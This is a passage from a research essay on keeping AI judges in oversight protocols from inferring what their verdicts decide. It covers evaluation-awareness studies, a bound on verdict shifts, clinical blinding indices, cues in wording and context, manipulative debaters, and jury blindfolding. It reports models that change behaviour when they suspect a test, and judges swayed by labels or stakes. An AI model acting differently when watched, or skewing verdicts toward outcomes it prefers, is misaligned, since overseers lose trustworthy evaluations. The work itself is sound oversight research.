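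The score depends on how researchers word the question. Li and colleagues assembled 20 versions, four from earlier work by Needham and colleagues and 16 new ones, then used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best ones for each model, up to five. The fixed set of five that Needham and colleagues had chosen for a single model understated some models' ability by as much as 0.08. The score also depends on where the transcripts come from. In one comparison, all six judges found Claude's ordinary transcripts less test-like than those of GPT or Gemini models, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in their ratings. Similarly, an overseer whose test questions come from two teams could mistakenly measure whether the judge recognises the team.

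A good score also shows only that a model can make this judgment when asked. It may never do so unprompted, and Li and colleagues deliberately did not measure its tendency to do so.

The overseer can test whether the judge uses the information by varying the stakes, keeping the facts fixed and measuring how much the verdicts shift, as Gupta and colleagues did with their notes about retraining and release. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines a similar measure for models under test, which compares a model's responses to the same task in test-like and ordinary contexts. This measure doesn't require the model to recognise the test.

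One of these can hold without the next. Suppose the release team's questions have even reference numbers and everyone else's have odd ones. A classifier would easily learn to tell them apart, but a judge might never look at the number. Or suppose a judge correctly guesses that its count will decide M's release, but every reply is either a flat refusal or a complete recipe. Then there are no borderline replies for the judge to treat leniently.

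Something like the first case occurs in real models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts to compute a direction in the internal activations of six open-weight models. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, this direction separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test showed no sign of evaluation awareness.

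They also found almost no correlation, prompt by prompt, between the internal signal and what the model wrote. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every prompt in the comparison came from the honesty test and nearly every response scored zero, which left little variation to correlate. Still, a probe can read much more than the model writes, so an overseer who only checked whether a judge mentioned the stakes would miss most of what the probe can read.

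A judge might also use a cue without inferring anything it could report. The word "released" could make it more careful even if it never guessed what was at stake. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes experimental evidence that detecting an evaluation, acting on it and representing it internally can vary partly independently. A judge that fails the guessing test may therefore still shift its verdicts. But it can't respond to information that never reaches it, which limits the shift.

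### A ceiling on the verdict shift

Keep the facts fixed, so that the same replies go to the judge whatever the stakes. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of shown material when nothing depends on the verdict, and *P*₁ the distribution when a release does. If the judge can learn of the stakes only through that material, then

|Pr(yes under *P*₁) − Pr(yes under *P*₀)| ≤ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) also gives an equivalent definition, which leads to a short proof that a judge's rates of "yes" on the two distributions differ by at most TV. If we draw items in pairs, one from each distribution, and match them so that the two are identical as often as possible, TV is the share of pairs that still differ. Two copies of the same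 judge, run with the same random seed, then each judge one item from every pair. They can reach different verdicts only on the mismatched pairs, so their rates of "yes" cannot differ by more than the share of those pairs.

In the example, if the phrase "safe enough" is the only difference between the questions, TV is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the rate of "yes" could shift by up to 75 percentage points. The phrase carries only 0.21 bits, partly because few questions decide a release. If half of them did, it would carry 0.48 bits, but the maximum shift would still be 75 points. An overseer worried about verdict shifts should therefore look at TV as well as bits.

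Small differences also add up over many replies. Suppose a cue appears in 8% of replies when a release is at issue and in 5% otherwise. The ceiling is 3 points for a judge that sees one reply. A judge that reads all 400 replies will see the cue about 32 times when a release is at issue and about 20 times otherwise. If the cue occurs independently in each reply, the ceiling on a single verdict about the whole batch is about 78 points.

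The actual shift can be far smaller than the ceiling. Gupta and colleagues told their judges the stakes, so the ceiling was 100 points, but the typical shift was one or two. The ceiling is most useful when it is low, because it then guarantees a small shift for every judge, including untested models and models that are trying to cheat.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, prove the same bound from the other direction. They wanted to pass on data about people without letting the recipient discriminate by a trait such as sex. If the recipient's decisions differ between two groups, somebody could use those decisions to guess a person's group, and the best guesser with all the data must do at least as well. Likewise, if verdicts shift with the stakes, somebody could use the verdicts to guess the stakes.

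With equal numbers of questions under each of two stakes, the best possible classifier is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so a classifier that is right 60% of the time shows that TV is at least 0.2. TV could be higher, and Madras and colleagues warn that a data owner who relies on a weak guesser will underestimate the possible unfairness. Similarly, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states that a model's action can carry no more bits of information about whether the model is under evaluation than its observations do.

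All of this depends on *X* covering everything the judge sees. The OpenAI testers who knew the date of the developer conference had information that no edit to the question could remove.

### When the stakes go with the facts

The bound assumes that the facts stay the same when the stakes change, but the two often change together. An overseer might ask for release verdicts mostly on models that did badly in an earlier screening. A judge that sees many harmful replies would then have reason to suspect that its verdict will decide a release. Rewording the question can't remove that clue, because the judge has to read the replies to count the harmful ones.

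*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that removing such a clue reduces accuracy. The theorem concerns predictions about social groups, but it applies directly here. Suppose 30% of replies are harmful when a release is at issue and 10% otherwise. For the verdicts to reveal nothing about the stakes, the judge must call the same share *r* of replies harmful in both cases. Its error rate is then at least |*r* − 30%| in the first case and at least |*r* − 10%| in the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points for any *r*. A perfectly accurate judge would call 20 points more replies harmful in the first case than in the second, without any bias.

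The overseer should therefore aim to remove only the information about the stakes that goes beyond the facts, and the tests have to allow for this. Madras and colleagues give a second version of their bound in which the guesser also receives the true label. An overseer could similarly train one classifier on the facts alone and another on the facts plus the shown material. Any improvement in guessing the stakes comes from the wording or the context, which the overseer might be able to change. This requires a test set with known answers, because the judge's job on a live question is to find out the facts.

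### Blinding indices

Clinical researchers have a ready-made way to summarise guesses. In a blinded trial, patients don't know whether they received the treatment or a placebo, and researchers can check this by asking them to guess, often with "don't know" as a third answer. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare the indices that turn the guesses into a number. The Bang index, which dates from 2004, is

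(right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers,

calculated separately for each group. Suppose 100 judges answer a question that decides a release. Afterwards 60 guess this correctly, 20 guess that nothing depends on it, and 20 say they don't know. The index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. Random guessing gives 0 on average, and a result of 0.4 is what one would see if 40 judges knew and the other 60 divided evenly among the three answers. Trialists often treat anything below 0.2, or less strictly 0.3, as successful blinding, though these cutoffs are ad hoc.

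A real trial produced a slightly worse result. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (2026) reports that 89 of 139 women who had the procedure guessed correctly, 18 guessed placebo and 32 didn't know, which gives an index of 0.51. The index for the placebo group was only 0.23.

Both groups' guesses matter, as an acupuncture trial in the comparison by Muñoz Laguna and colleagues shows. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, which gives a perfect score of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had the sham treatment also thought it was real. The patients couldn't tell the difference and nearly all assumed their treatment was real. A judge that classifies every question as deciding a release would likewise seem able to tell which questions do, if the overseer tested it only on those.

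The older James index, from 1996, covers all groups at once and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect blinding and random guessing gives 0.5. It gives the most weight to "don't know", which can hide a problem. If 15 of 100 people in each group guess, all correctly, and the other 85 say they don't know, the James index is a reassuring 0.85 and the Bang index is 0.15. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical Trials* reports that Bang and colleagues worried that people say "don't know" to seem balanced. Chatbots trained to hedge seem at least as likely to do this, so it would be better to ask an AI judge for a probability.

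The closest medical parallel to an AI oversight protocol is a 2023 trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial readings without being told whether an AI or a sonographer had made them. The Bang index was 0.07 for the AI's readings and 0.09 for the sonographers', so the cardiologists mostly couldn't tell the two apart.

A serious objection to all these indices is that patients may guess correctly because of the outcome. Patients who feel better tend to think they had the real treatment, and if the treatment works they will often be right, even if the blinding was flawless. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* makes this point about guesses collected during or after a trial, and cites a review in which only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported any test of blinding. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials no longer require one. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate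 blinding report enhanced placebo effects for intervention groups and nocebo effects for placebo groups?* calls this change regrettable and attributes it to uncertainty about whether effective treatments cause unblinding or the reverse.

A judge's guess has the same weakness. A judge that has just counted fifteen harmful replies may guess that a release is at issue because the finding seems important. Its guess would then result from the verdict, so it wouldn't show whether a suspicion about the release had influenced the verdict. The endometrial scratching trial addressed this by randomly assigning women to guess early or late. With an AI judge, an overseer can go further by giving a fresh copy the question without the replies and asking only what the answer will be used for. That copy has no verdict to reason back from, and its guess can't affect the copy that gives the real verdict. It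 will miss any clues in the replies, so the overseer would still want some guesses from judges that have read everything.

### What a sealed verdict proves

Not telling people something is much easier than making sure they can't work it out. *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* describes a trial of zinc for the common cold in which blinding failed because zinc has a distinctive taste, a problem that could occur even if the trial's paperwork were perfect.

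Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose a cryptographic version of that paperwork. They worry that a judge model may change its score when it learns which model wrote an answer. Under their protocol, the judge receives the answer without a name, chooses a score and a secret random value called a salt, and posts a one-way hash of the two on a blockchain. Nobody can read the score from the hash, and the salt stops anyone from finding it by hashing every possible score. The model that wrote the answer then reveals its identity, and the judge publishes its score and salt. A program on the blockchain hashes these again and accepts the score only if the result matches the posted hash.

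Their evidence that judges need this is thin. They had seven models score answers to 58 questions with and without the name of the model that wrote each answer, and report that one judge gave an Indian model, Sarvam M, seven more points on questions about the geopolitics of computer chips when its name was shown. But they ran many such comparisons without correcting for how many they ran. In their results for all the factual and all the subjective questions, 3 of 36 pairings of judge and answering model pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and chance alone would produce about two. They also subtract the named score from the anonymous one, so a positive gap should mean a penalty for the named model, but they read it as a bonus.

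The protocol could still be useful, whatever the size of that bias. An overseer could adapt it by sealing the decision rule before the judge starts work and opening it after the verdict, which would also prevent the overseer from quietly moving the threshold once the count is in. But the record would prove at most that nobody told the judge the rule before it committed to a verdict, assuming nobody sent it a private message. It wouldn't prove that the judge was unable to work out the stakes. Pardasani and Singh concede that a judge might recognise an author by its style, and a judge asked whether M is "safe enough to be released" can infer the stakes from the wording alone. To support the stronger claim, the overseer could have the judge seal a guess about the stakes with its verdict, and publish the blinding index along with the scores.

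## What gives the stakes away: wording, subject matter and context

To keep a judge from working out the stakes, an overseer has to find what in the judge's input reveals them. In the question about model M, the cue could be the wording ("safe enough", "to be released"), the subject (pathogens), or the context, which is everything else the judge receives, such as its system prompt, the name of the file that holds the replies, and the questions it answered earlier. The overseer can change the wording freely and most of the context with some care, but usually has to leave the subject as it is.

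### Wording

The words "safe enough" and "to be released" are the obvious cues in the question about model M, but its yes-or-no form is also a cue, because someone who only wanted to know how often M gives harmful help would ask for a number.

Deleting the telltale words doesn't remove that last cue. The question "Does M give harmful help on at most 2% of these requests?" leaves out safety and release but includes the threshold, which may be more useful to a biased judge than the purpose. With 400 requests, the judge can calculate that the ninth harmful reply changes the answer. A judge asked only for a count may guess that there is a limit, but it can't tell whether the limit is 8 or 40, or therefore which of its decisions matter.

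The word "should" also gives the stakes away. "Should M refuse more of these requests?" is a request for a recommendation, and people seldom request recommendations they have no intention of following. Naming a policy can reveal even more. If the question is whether M "meets the developer's release standard for biological risk", and the developer has published that standard, a judge model may have been trained on it and be able to predict exactly what follows from a "no".

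These points follow from what the words ordinarily mean, but experiments on related cues give some idea of how strongly models react. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open-weight models harmful and harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, and varied a short note before each request. A note calling the conversation a formal AI safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points. A note about logging responses to improve the product raised them by 2.5 points. A third note, about an AI safety team reviewing the logs for compliance with usage policies, raised them by 7.1 points without using the words "test" or "evaluation".

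Garg and colleagues compare the two notes about logging to isolate the effect of hinting at an evaluation. The gap of 4.6 points was in the same direction in all 24 combinations of model and language. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect, because only the safety-team note mentions usage policies, and that reminder could make a model stricter whether or not it suspects a test. Either way, an overseer who searched the prompt for forbidden words would have missed this cue.

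Those models were answering requests, whereas *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges by planting cues about the right verdict in the material they read. Cues that asserted something about the work changed verdicts far more than cues that only asked the judge to check for it. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure also did more damage than false claims of success. These cues were about the verdict, not its consequences. If judges respond to cues about stakes in the same way, a passing remark that M launches on Friday would do more harm than an instruction to consider whether M is ready to launch.

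### Subject matter

Suppose the overseer asks, "How many of these 400 replies contain working instructions for the procedure named in the request?" The wording now reveals very little about the stakes, but the judge still has to read replies about growing dangerous pathogens, and these suggest a safety test. The judge can also guess that a high count is unlikely to help M.

The subject matter still doesn't settle whether M's release depends on the count. A developer might instead want the same count to choose training examples for a filter, or a researcher might want it to check the judge's accuracy. How much the subject matter reveals therefore depends on how often people request such counts for each purpose, and a judge model's estimate of this comes largely from its training data.

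Some evidence suggests that models register serious subject matter even without obvious giveaway words. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to pick out "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could lead to substantial real-world consequences. The probes' inputs were the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. In its first attempts, particular words too often revealed the stakes, so the researchers made the examples more varied and removed those that a few words gave away.

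The probes worked well on outside data, including medical records and chatbot conversations. The best type had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets, though this figure is somewhat inflated because McKenzie and colleagues had discarded the conversations whose stakes GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. On the test data, with a threshold that flagged only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. Probes that used the whole text did better than one that used only the model's state at the last token, which suggests that the information is spread through a conversation and that deleting a few words would not remove it.

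These probes detect the stakes of a conversation, which are different from the stakes of a verdict. A request for help with a pathogen is serious whether the count of harmful replies decides M's release or only appears in a student's thesis. To find out whether a judge represents the stakes of its verdict, researchers would have to show it the same replies under different decision rules and compare its activations.

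### Context

Clues in the context are the easiest to overlook, because most of the context was never written with the judge in mind. An overseer may word the question carefully but send the replies in a file called "release_gate_final", or forget to remove a line about supporting the biosecurity team from the system prompt. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a cue had the most effect in the system prompt or in a final user message, and roughly half as much in the middle of the record the judge was inspecting.

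A tag or label can also be a cue. When Garg and colleagues announced a safety evaluation in a machine-style configuration tag, refusals of harmful requests rose by 9.0 points, about two-thirds of the effect of announcing it in words. In *The Silent Judge*, Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between pairs of responses, each labelled with an origin and a date. Both judges preferred responses labelled 2025 to those labelled 1950, and responses labelled as an expert's to those labelled as an ordinary person's or a language model's. They almost never mentioned the labels when explaining their choices, much like the coding agents that graded answers in a labelled spreadsheet.

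Newer judges still seem to have this problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of bias and finds that the median language-model judge of 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

A judge can also get information from outside the task. Betley and colleagues note that a model may find biasing facts in a code base, or in the memories an assistant stores about its user. If an overseer discusses M's launch with an assistant that keeps such memories, then later asks it to count harmful replies, careful wording will do little to hide the stakes.

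A question's style can suggest who is asking. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs. In each pair, one paragraph imitated an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary, long sentences and citations, and the other imitated an ordinary user. The team asked several models whether they were in an evaluation or talking to a real user. The researcher style raised the rate of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 points, even when the system prompt said the model was in ordinary use. In a separate test, models that reason before answering suspected an evaluation 9 to 31 points more often than versions of the same models that don't.

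Baek and colleagues attribute the first result to style alone, but the two sample paragraphs they print also differ in topic. The researcher writes about managing cryptographic keys, and the ordinary user writes about reactions to a product launch. Some of the effect may therefore come from subject matter. The distinction matters little to an overseer whose questions come from a safety team, because those questions will probably have both the style and the topics typical of a safety team.

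### The length of a battery

A long series of questions may reveal much more about the stakes than a single question does. Suppose a judge starts with a 10% chance that its answer will help decide a release, and that questions like the one it is given are twice as common in release tests as in other work. That question raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. Five such questions, if each is independent evidence, double the odds five times, to 32:9, a probability of 78%.

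Personality questionnaires show much the same effect. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave language models a 100-item questionnaire in batches of different sizes, each in a new session. When GPT-4 answered 20 items per session rather than one, it described itself as more conscientious, agreeable, open and extraverted, and less neurotic. The average change was very large, at 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

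The researchers also tested whether the models could recognize a personality survey. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 did so more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was taking one, a single item produced about the same shift as five items did without that statement.

Unlike the experiments that state the stakes, this one covers every step from a cue to an inference to a changed answer. One weakness is that a model answering 20 items together may adjust its answers to fit one another, but the result with a single announced item suggests that recognition still causes much of the change. Recognition doesn't determine the size of the shift, though. Between one item and ten, GPT-4's answers moved by 1.06 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and Claude 3 Haiku's by 0.29.

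Paraphrasing the items left the bias about as large as before, as one would expect if the models recognised the subject rather than the exact words. Reversing the items, so that agreeing meant admitting to something undesirable, cut the bias by roughly half. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but *The Personality Trap* (2026) still lists the problem as a concern when giving such questionnaires to language models.

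The obvious precaution for the judge of M is to give each of the 400 replies to a fresh copy that sees only that reply. This makes the judge somewhat less consistent, because no copy can check how another arguable reply was judged.

### Recognising a test is different from recognising the stakes

Most research on cues is about whether a model can tell that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small open-weight models whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, and why they thought so. They sorted the explanations into categories from Needham and colleagues (2025): the format of the task, such as multiple choice; artificial details, such as invented websites; memory of a known benchmark; and reasoning about why anyone would ask.

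Format and artificial details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. In models with 12 billion or more, that share fell to about 60%, while memory and reasoning rose to about 35%. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but they also traced two models' "evaluation" answers back to individual words and symbols in the prompt. The top 5% of these accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger. Evidence from six small models can't establish what a frontier model does, but if the trend continues, tidying up a question's format will hide its purpose less and less as models grow.

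Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they recognize tests. Heidari and colleagues, whose probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones, found that pushing a model's activations toward the "evaluation" side made it write about being evaluated more often, so the direction they found has some influence on what the model does. But scores from such probes are a poor basis for comparing judges. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 versions of such a probe by wrapping identical tasks in different announcements of a test or of ordinary use. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, changing only the announcement of ordinary use moved the correlation between size and score from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores.

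A judge can recognise a test without knowing what its verdict decides, so even a perfect detector of tests would not measure leakage. The judge in the running example might realise that somebody is testing M, which is nearly obvious from the replies. It might suspect that somebody is testing the judge itself by comparing its count with a known answer. Or it might realise that M's release depends on the count. Only this last belief is about the stakes, and only it would give the judge a reason to push the count in a particular direction.

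A judge that suspects its accuracy is being tested has reason to think that nothing else depends on its answer. In the Donation Bet, Claude Opus 4.7's bias almost disappeared when Betley and colleagues told it that the prompt was an evaluation. A judge that is good at spotting experiments may therefore look less biased in an experiment on stakes than it would be when its answer has real consequences.

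### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No known experiment shows an AI judge's verdicts shifting because of stakes it inferred from wording alone. Gupta and colleagues warn about any judge that "could infer" what its verdicts will lead to, but the notes they used stated the consequences. The closest result is in AGI Tweet, where tagging Anthropic raised Claude Opus 4.7's forecast even though the prompt mentioned no consequence. But the model was forecasting, not judging, and a general preference for Anthropic would explain the shift without the model inferring any stakes.

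The experiment would not be hard to design. A researcher could take replies with known labels and ask the judge for the same count in two wordings, with the same definition of harmful help. One wording would be neutral, and the other would call M a "release candidate" without saying what the count was for. To check that the cue worked, the researcher would ask fresh copies of the judge to guess the stakes under each wording. *ContextAdapt* (2026) uses a similar design to study models' own behavior, comparing low-stakes and high-stakes versions of a scenario in which the appropriate response stays the same.

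A test of whether hints at the stakes shift verdicts would need to be large. The notes that stated the stakes typically moved verdicts by one or two percentage points, and a hint would presumably do less. If a judge calls 30% of replies harmful, detecting a one-point shift with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 33,000 independent verdicts per wording. Using the same replies under both wordings would reduce this number, probably by a lot, but Gupta and colleagues' 1,520 responses per condition would still be too few unless the judge was very consistent.

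### Debaters who reveal the stakes

In a debate, the debaters write some of what the judge reads, so they can reveal the stakes even when the overseer's question is neutral. Suppose two models debate whether one of the arguable replies counts as harmful help. The debater arguing that it does could say that a mistake here might lead to deaths, and the other could say that hospitals are waiting for M. Neither claim is relevant to what the reply contains, but the judge would learn from either one that a release is at issue.

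One of the debaters will usually have a reason to reveal the stakes, because if knowing them would change the judge's verdict, the change would help one side. The opponent can object that the consequences are irrelevant, but objecting confirms that they exist.

The instructions in published debate experiments do little to keep debaters from revealing the stakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructed debaters to use "persuasive rhetoric" along with logic and to treat winning as their primary objective, and the guidelines in its prompt did not limit talk of consequences. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) went further and instructed the judge to consider real-world consequences when weighing each argument. That may suit a debate about public policy, but it would defeat any attempt to blind a judge to the stakes. A hint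 about the stakes might matter most on questions of opinion, where *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that an AI judge's prior beliefs play a significant part.

Whether such appeals work on people is still unknown. In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues reported a study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, in which 369 people each judged a debate between two models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used one of four manipulative styles: exploiting an early impression, relying on fallacies, using jargon, or making its case longer. These styles moved judgments toward the manipulating side by an average of 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues did not test appeals to consequences, which were not among the four styles or the seven fallacies they used.

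The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of an average piece of rhetoric, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none the other way. No single style had a statistically significant effect. Still, the result shows that an opponent's chance to reply doesn't cancel out manipulation. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulating side. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so some judges may discount an appeal to consequences if they recognise it as a tactic.

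Hiding the stakes from the judge therefore means hiding them from the debaters too, or restricting what the debaters can say. Hiding them from the debaters helps only if they can't guess them, and debaters stronger than the judge will probably guess more easily than it does. Restricting what they say is more promising. Liu and colleagues told their debaters to introduce no evidence from outside the story, and an overseer could similarly limit debaters to claims about the text of M's reply and the definition of harmful help. A separate model could check each statement and remove violations before the judge saw them. It would easily catch "a mistake here might kill people", but would have more trouble with a debater who urged the judge to be especially careful with this case.

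## What jurors do when the effect of their verdict is withheld

Courts have kept juries from knowing some effects of their verdicts for more than a century. In many American civil trials, the jury decides what happened and how much harm it did, and the court then applies a rule the jury hasn't been told about. Lawyers call this "blindfolding". In this section, the jury corresponds to the judge in an oversight protocol, and "the court" means the official on the bench. Researchers have tested blindfolding by showing the same filmed trial to people who knew the rule and people who didn't. How well it works seems to depend on what jurors assume when they aren't told the rule.

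### Two rules that courts have hidden

One of these rules comes from antitrust law. A company that has lost money to a price-fixing agreement can sue for compensation. The jury decides how much the company lost, and the court triples that figure. Congress wanted the extra money to punish price-fixers, deter others and encourage victims to sue. *Blindfolding the Jury* (Diamond, Casper and Ostergren, 1989) reports that courts generally told juries about the tripling until the early 1970s. A federal appeals court ruled against telling them in 1974, and several others followed. They feared that jurors would reduce the award to stop the plaintiff from getting a windfall. Nobody had tested whether jurors would do so, although jurors interviewed after some big antitrust cases had said they would have awarded less if they had known.

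The other rule concerns people who are partly to blame for their own injuries. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces their compensation by their share of the fault, so someone who is 20% to blame collects 80% of the loss. Most states also deny compensation entirely once the plaintiff's fault reaches a cutoff. Where the cutoff is 50%, a plaintiff who lost $500,000 receives $255,000 if the jury puts her fault at 49% and nothing if the jury puts it at 50%. A juror who feels sorry for her and knows about the cutoff has a reason to choose 49%.

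Wisconsin's supreme court held in 1890 that jurors must not consider how their answers will affect the parties, and the state kept this rule when it adopted comparative negligence in 1931. Other states copied the rule at first, but from the 1970s most of them abandoned it. Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998), in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*, found that only four of the 33 states with a cutoff still hid it from jurors. Illinois was one of the four. In 1986 its legislature had required courts to tell juries about the cutoff, but in 1995 it prohibited this in the hope of reducing awards against businesses. The state's supreme court struck down the whole 1995 act in 1997.

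The argument for hiding either rule from jurors is the same as for hiding the threshold from the judge of model M. The legislature has already decided what should follow from each finding, so a juror who adjusts a finding to get a different result is overruling the legislature.

### What jurors awarded when they knew

Diamond and Casper, in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (1992), tested the antitrust rule on 1,022 people who had come to a courthouse near Chicago for jury service. Of those invited, 91% agreed to take part, which makes this a much better sample than the usual group of students. The participants watched a 75-minute film, with professional actors, of a trial in which a road builder sued two suppliers of crushed rock for fixing their prices. An earlier trial had established that the agreement was illegal, so the jurors only had to decide how much money the road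 builder had lost because of it. The road builder's expert put the loss at $490,000, and the suppliers' expert put it at $35,000.

The films differed in what the court told the jurors at the end. They also differed in which side's expert used a statistical model, but this made no significant difference to the awards. All the jurors in the table below had instructions to award only what would compensate the road builder. The figures are what they wrote down individually, before any discussion.

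| What the court said | Jurors | Average award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about tripling | 139 | $211,960 |
| The award will be tripled | 141 | $155,281 |
| It will be tripled, but ignore this | 141 | $176,067 |
| It will be tripled, ignore this, and here is why | 150 | $213,722 |
| The court will add an amount for punishment if necessary | 142 | $259,172 |

Jurors who were told only about the tripling awarded 27% less than jurors who heard nothing about it, so the appeals courts were right to worry. But they didn't cancel the tripling completely, which would have meant awarding about $71,000, so a plaintiff would still have received far more with tripling than without it.

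Some jurors heard an explanation that Congress had tripled awards to punish and deter price-fixing, and that reducing an award to offset the tripling would defeat that purpose. They awarded almost exactly as much as jurors who didn't know about the tripling. Diamond and Casper conclude that people follow an instruction to ignore something when they are given a reason for it, and that the instruction alone doesn't work.

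The second half of that conclusion goes beyond the data. Jurors whom the court told to ignore the tripling awarded about $21,000 more than those who merely knew of it. The difference is not statistically significant, but individual awards ranged from nothing to $1.47 million, so the estimate is very rough. Judging from the published test result, the admonition could have lowered awards by about $20,000 or raised them by about $60,000, and a $60,000 increase would have undone the whole effect of knowing about the tripling. Diamond and Casper also tested the explanation against the other two informed groups combined, one of which had received no admonition. Compared with the admonished group alone, the explained group awarded about $38,000 more, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. Giving jurors a reason probably does help, but how much it adds to a plain instruction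 is less certain than the paper implies.

The explanation may also have worked partly by accident. It mentioned punishment and deterrence, and Diamond and Casper found that jurors who heard those words rated the suppliers as slightly more blameworthy. Jurors who blamed the suppliers more tended to award more. Some jurors who heard the explanation might therefore have still lowered their awards to account for the tripling, but raised them by about as much because they blamed the suppliers more.

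Telling jurors only part of the rule can backfire, as the last row of the table shows. A law review article had suggested telling jurors that the court would deal with punishment, so that they wouldn't add anything for it themselves. Jurors given this instruction were not told about the tripling, only that the court would add an amount for punishment if it thought one was needed. They gave the highest awards of all, $47,000 above those who were told nothing. Diamond and Casper think the mention of punishment made the case seem more serious, while the vague wording left jurors unsure that the court would do enough, so they raised the award themselves.

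Some of the jurors then deliberated in groups, mostly of six. The 70 juries awarded about a quarter more than their members had on average beforehand, but the effect of knowing about the tripling persisted. In the transcripts, juries that knew of the tripling and had no instruction to ignore it mentioned it about 20 times each, compared with 4.5 times for those with the bare admonition and 3.2 times for those with the explanation. The admonition greatly reduced discussion of the tripling but at best only partly stopped it from affecting awards, so the transcripts alone would have made the instruction look more effective than it was.

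### Jurors guess what they are not told

Blindfolding seems to have worked in the antitrust experiment, though under favorable conditions. Jurors who were told nothing about the tripling of awards gave as much as jurors who were told everything. Few people may have known about tripling beforehand, since Diamond and colleagues surveyed 192 registered voters in Illinois and found only two who knew that courts triple antitrust awards. Diamond and Casper had also expected blindfolded jurors to add money for punishment, in the belief that nobody else would. But the transcripts contain little talk of punishment, and even jurors who were free to award whatever seemed reasonable gave only $221,101.

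On other subjects, jurors arrive with strong assumptions. Diamond and colleagues argue that the theory of blindfolding treats jurors as if they had none and would decide on the evidence alone when the court withholds information. In practice, jurors guess at what was withheld, and their guesses may be less accurate than what the court would have told them.

In car accident cases, for example, courts generally don't let the jury hear whether the defendant has liability insurance, because jurors might be generous with an insurance company's money. Diamond and colleagues described an accident to their 192 voters and asked who was at fault and what the driver should pay. Nearly a quarter of them brought up insurance without prompting. At that rate, more than 80% of six-person juries would include someone who thought of it. They also cite a survey of 286 jurors from civil trials, in which just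 over half had believed that the defendant was insured and 15% said that their beliefs about insurance had affected the verdict. The rule doesn't stop jurors who assume the defendant is insured from being generous, and it does harm if they are wrong, because he may have to pay an award that they meant an insurance company to pay.

A wrong guess about the effect of a verdict can matter much more in a capital case. When Diamond and colleagues wrote, some states required life in prison without parole for certain murderers if the jury did not sentence them to death, but the defendant had no right to have the jury told this. Jurors who assumed that a murderer would otherwise be free in fifteen or twenty years might vote for death to prevent it. In one Illinois case, the jury interrupted its deliberations to ask whether it could be sure that the man would never be released. In a 1985 Gallup poll,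 support for the death penalty for murder fell from 72% to 56% when the alternative was life without parole, which suggests that the answer to the jury's question matters a great deal. The people polled had not sat through a trial, so jurors might respond differently. Still, it is hard to see what a court gains by leaving such a mistake uncorrected.

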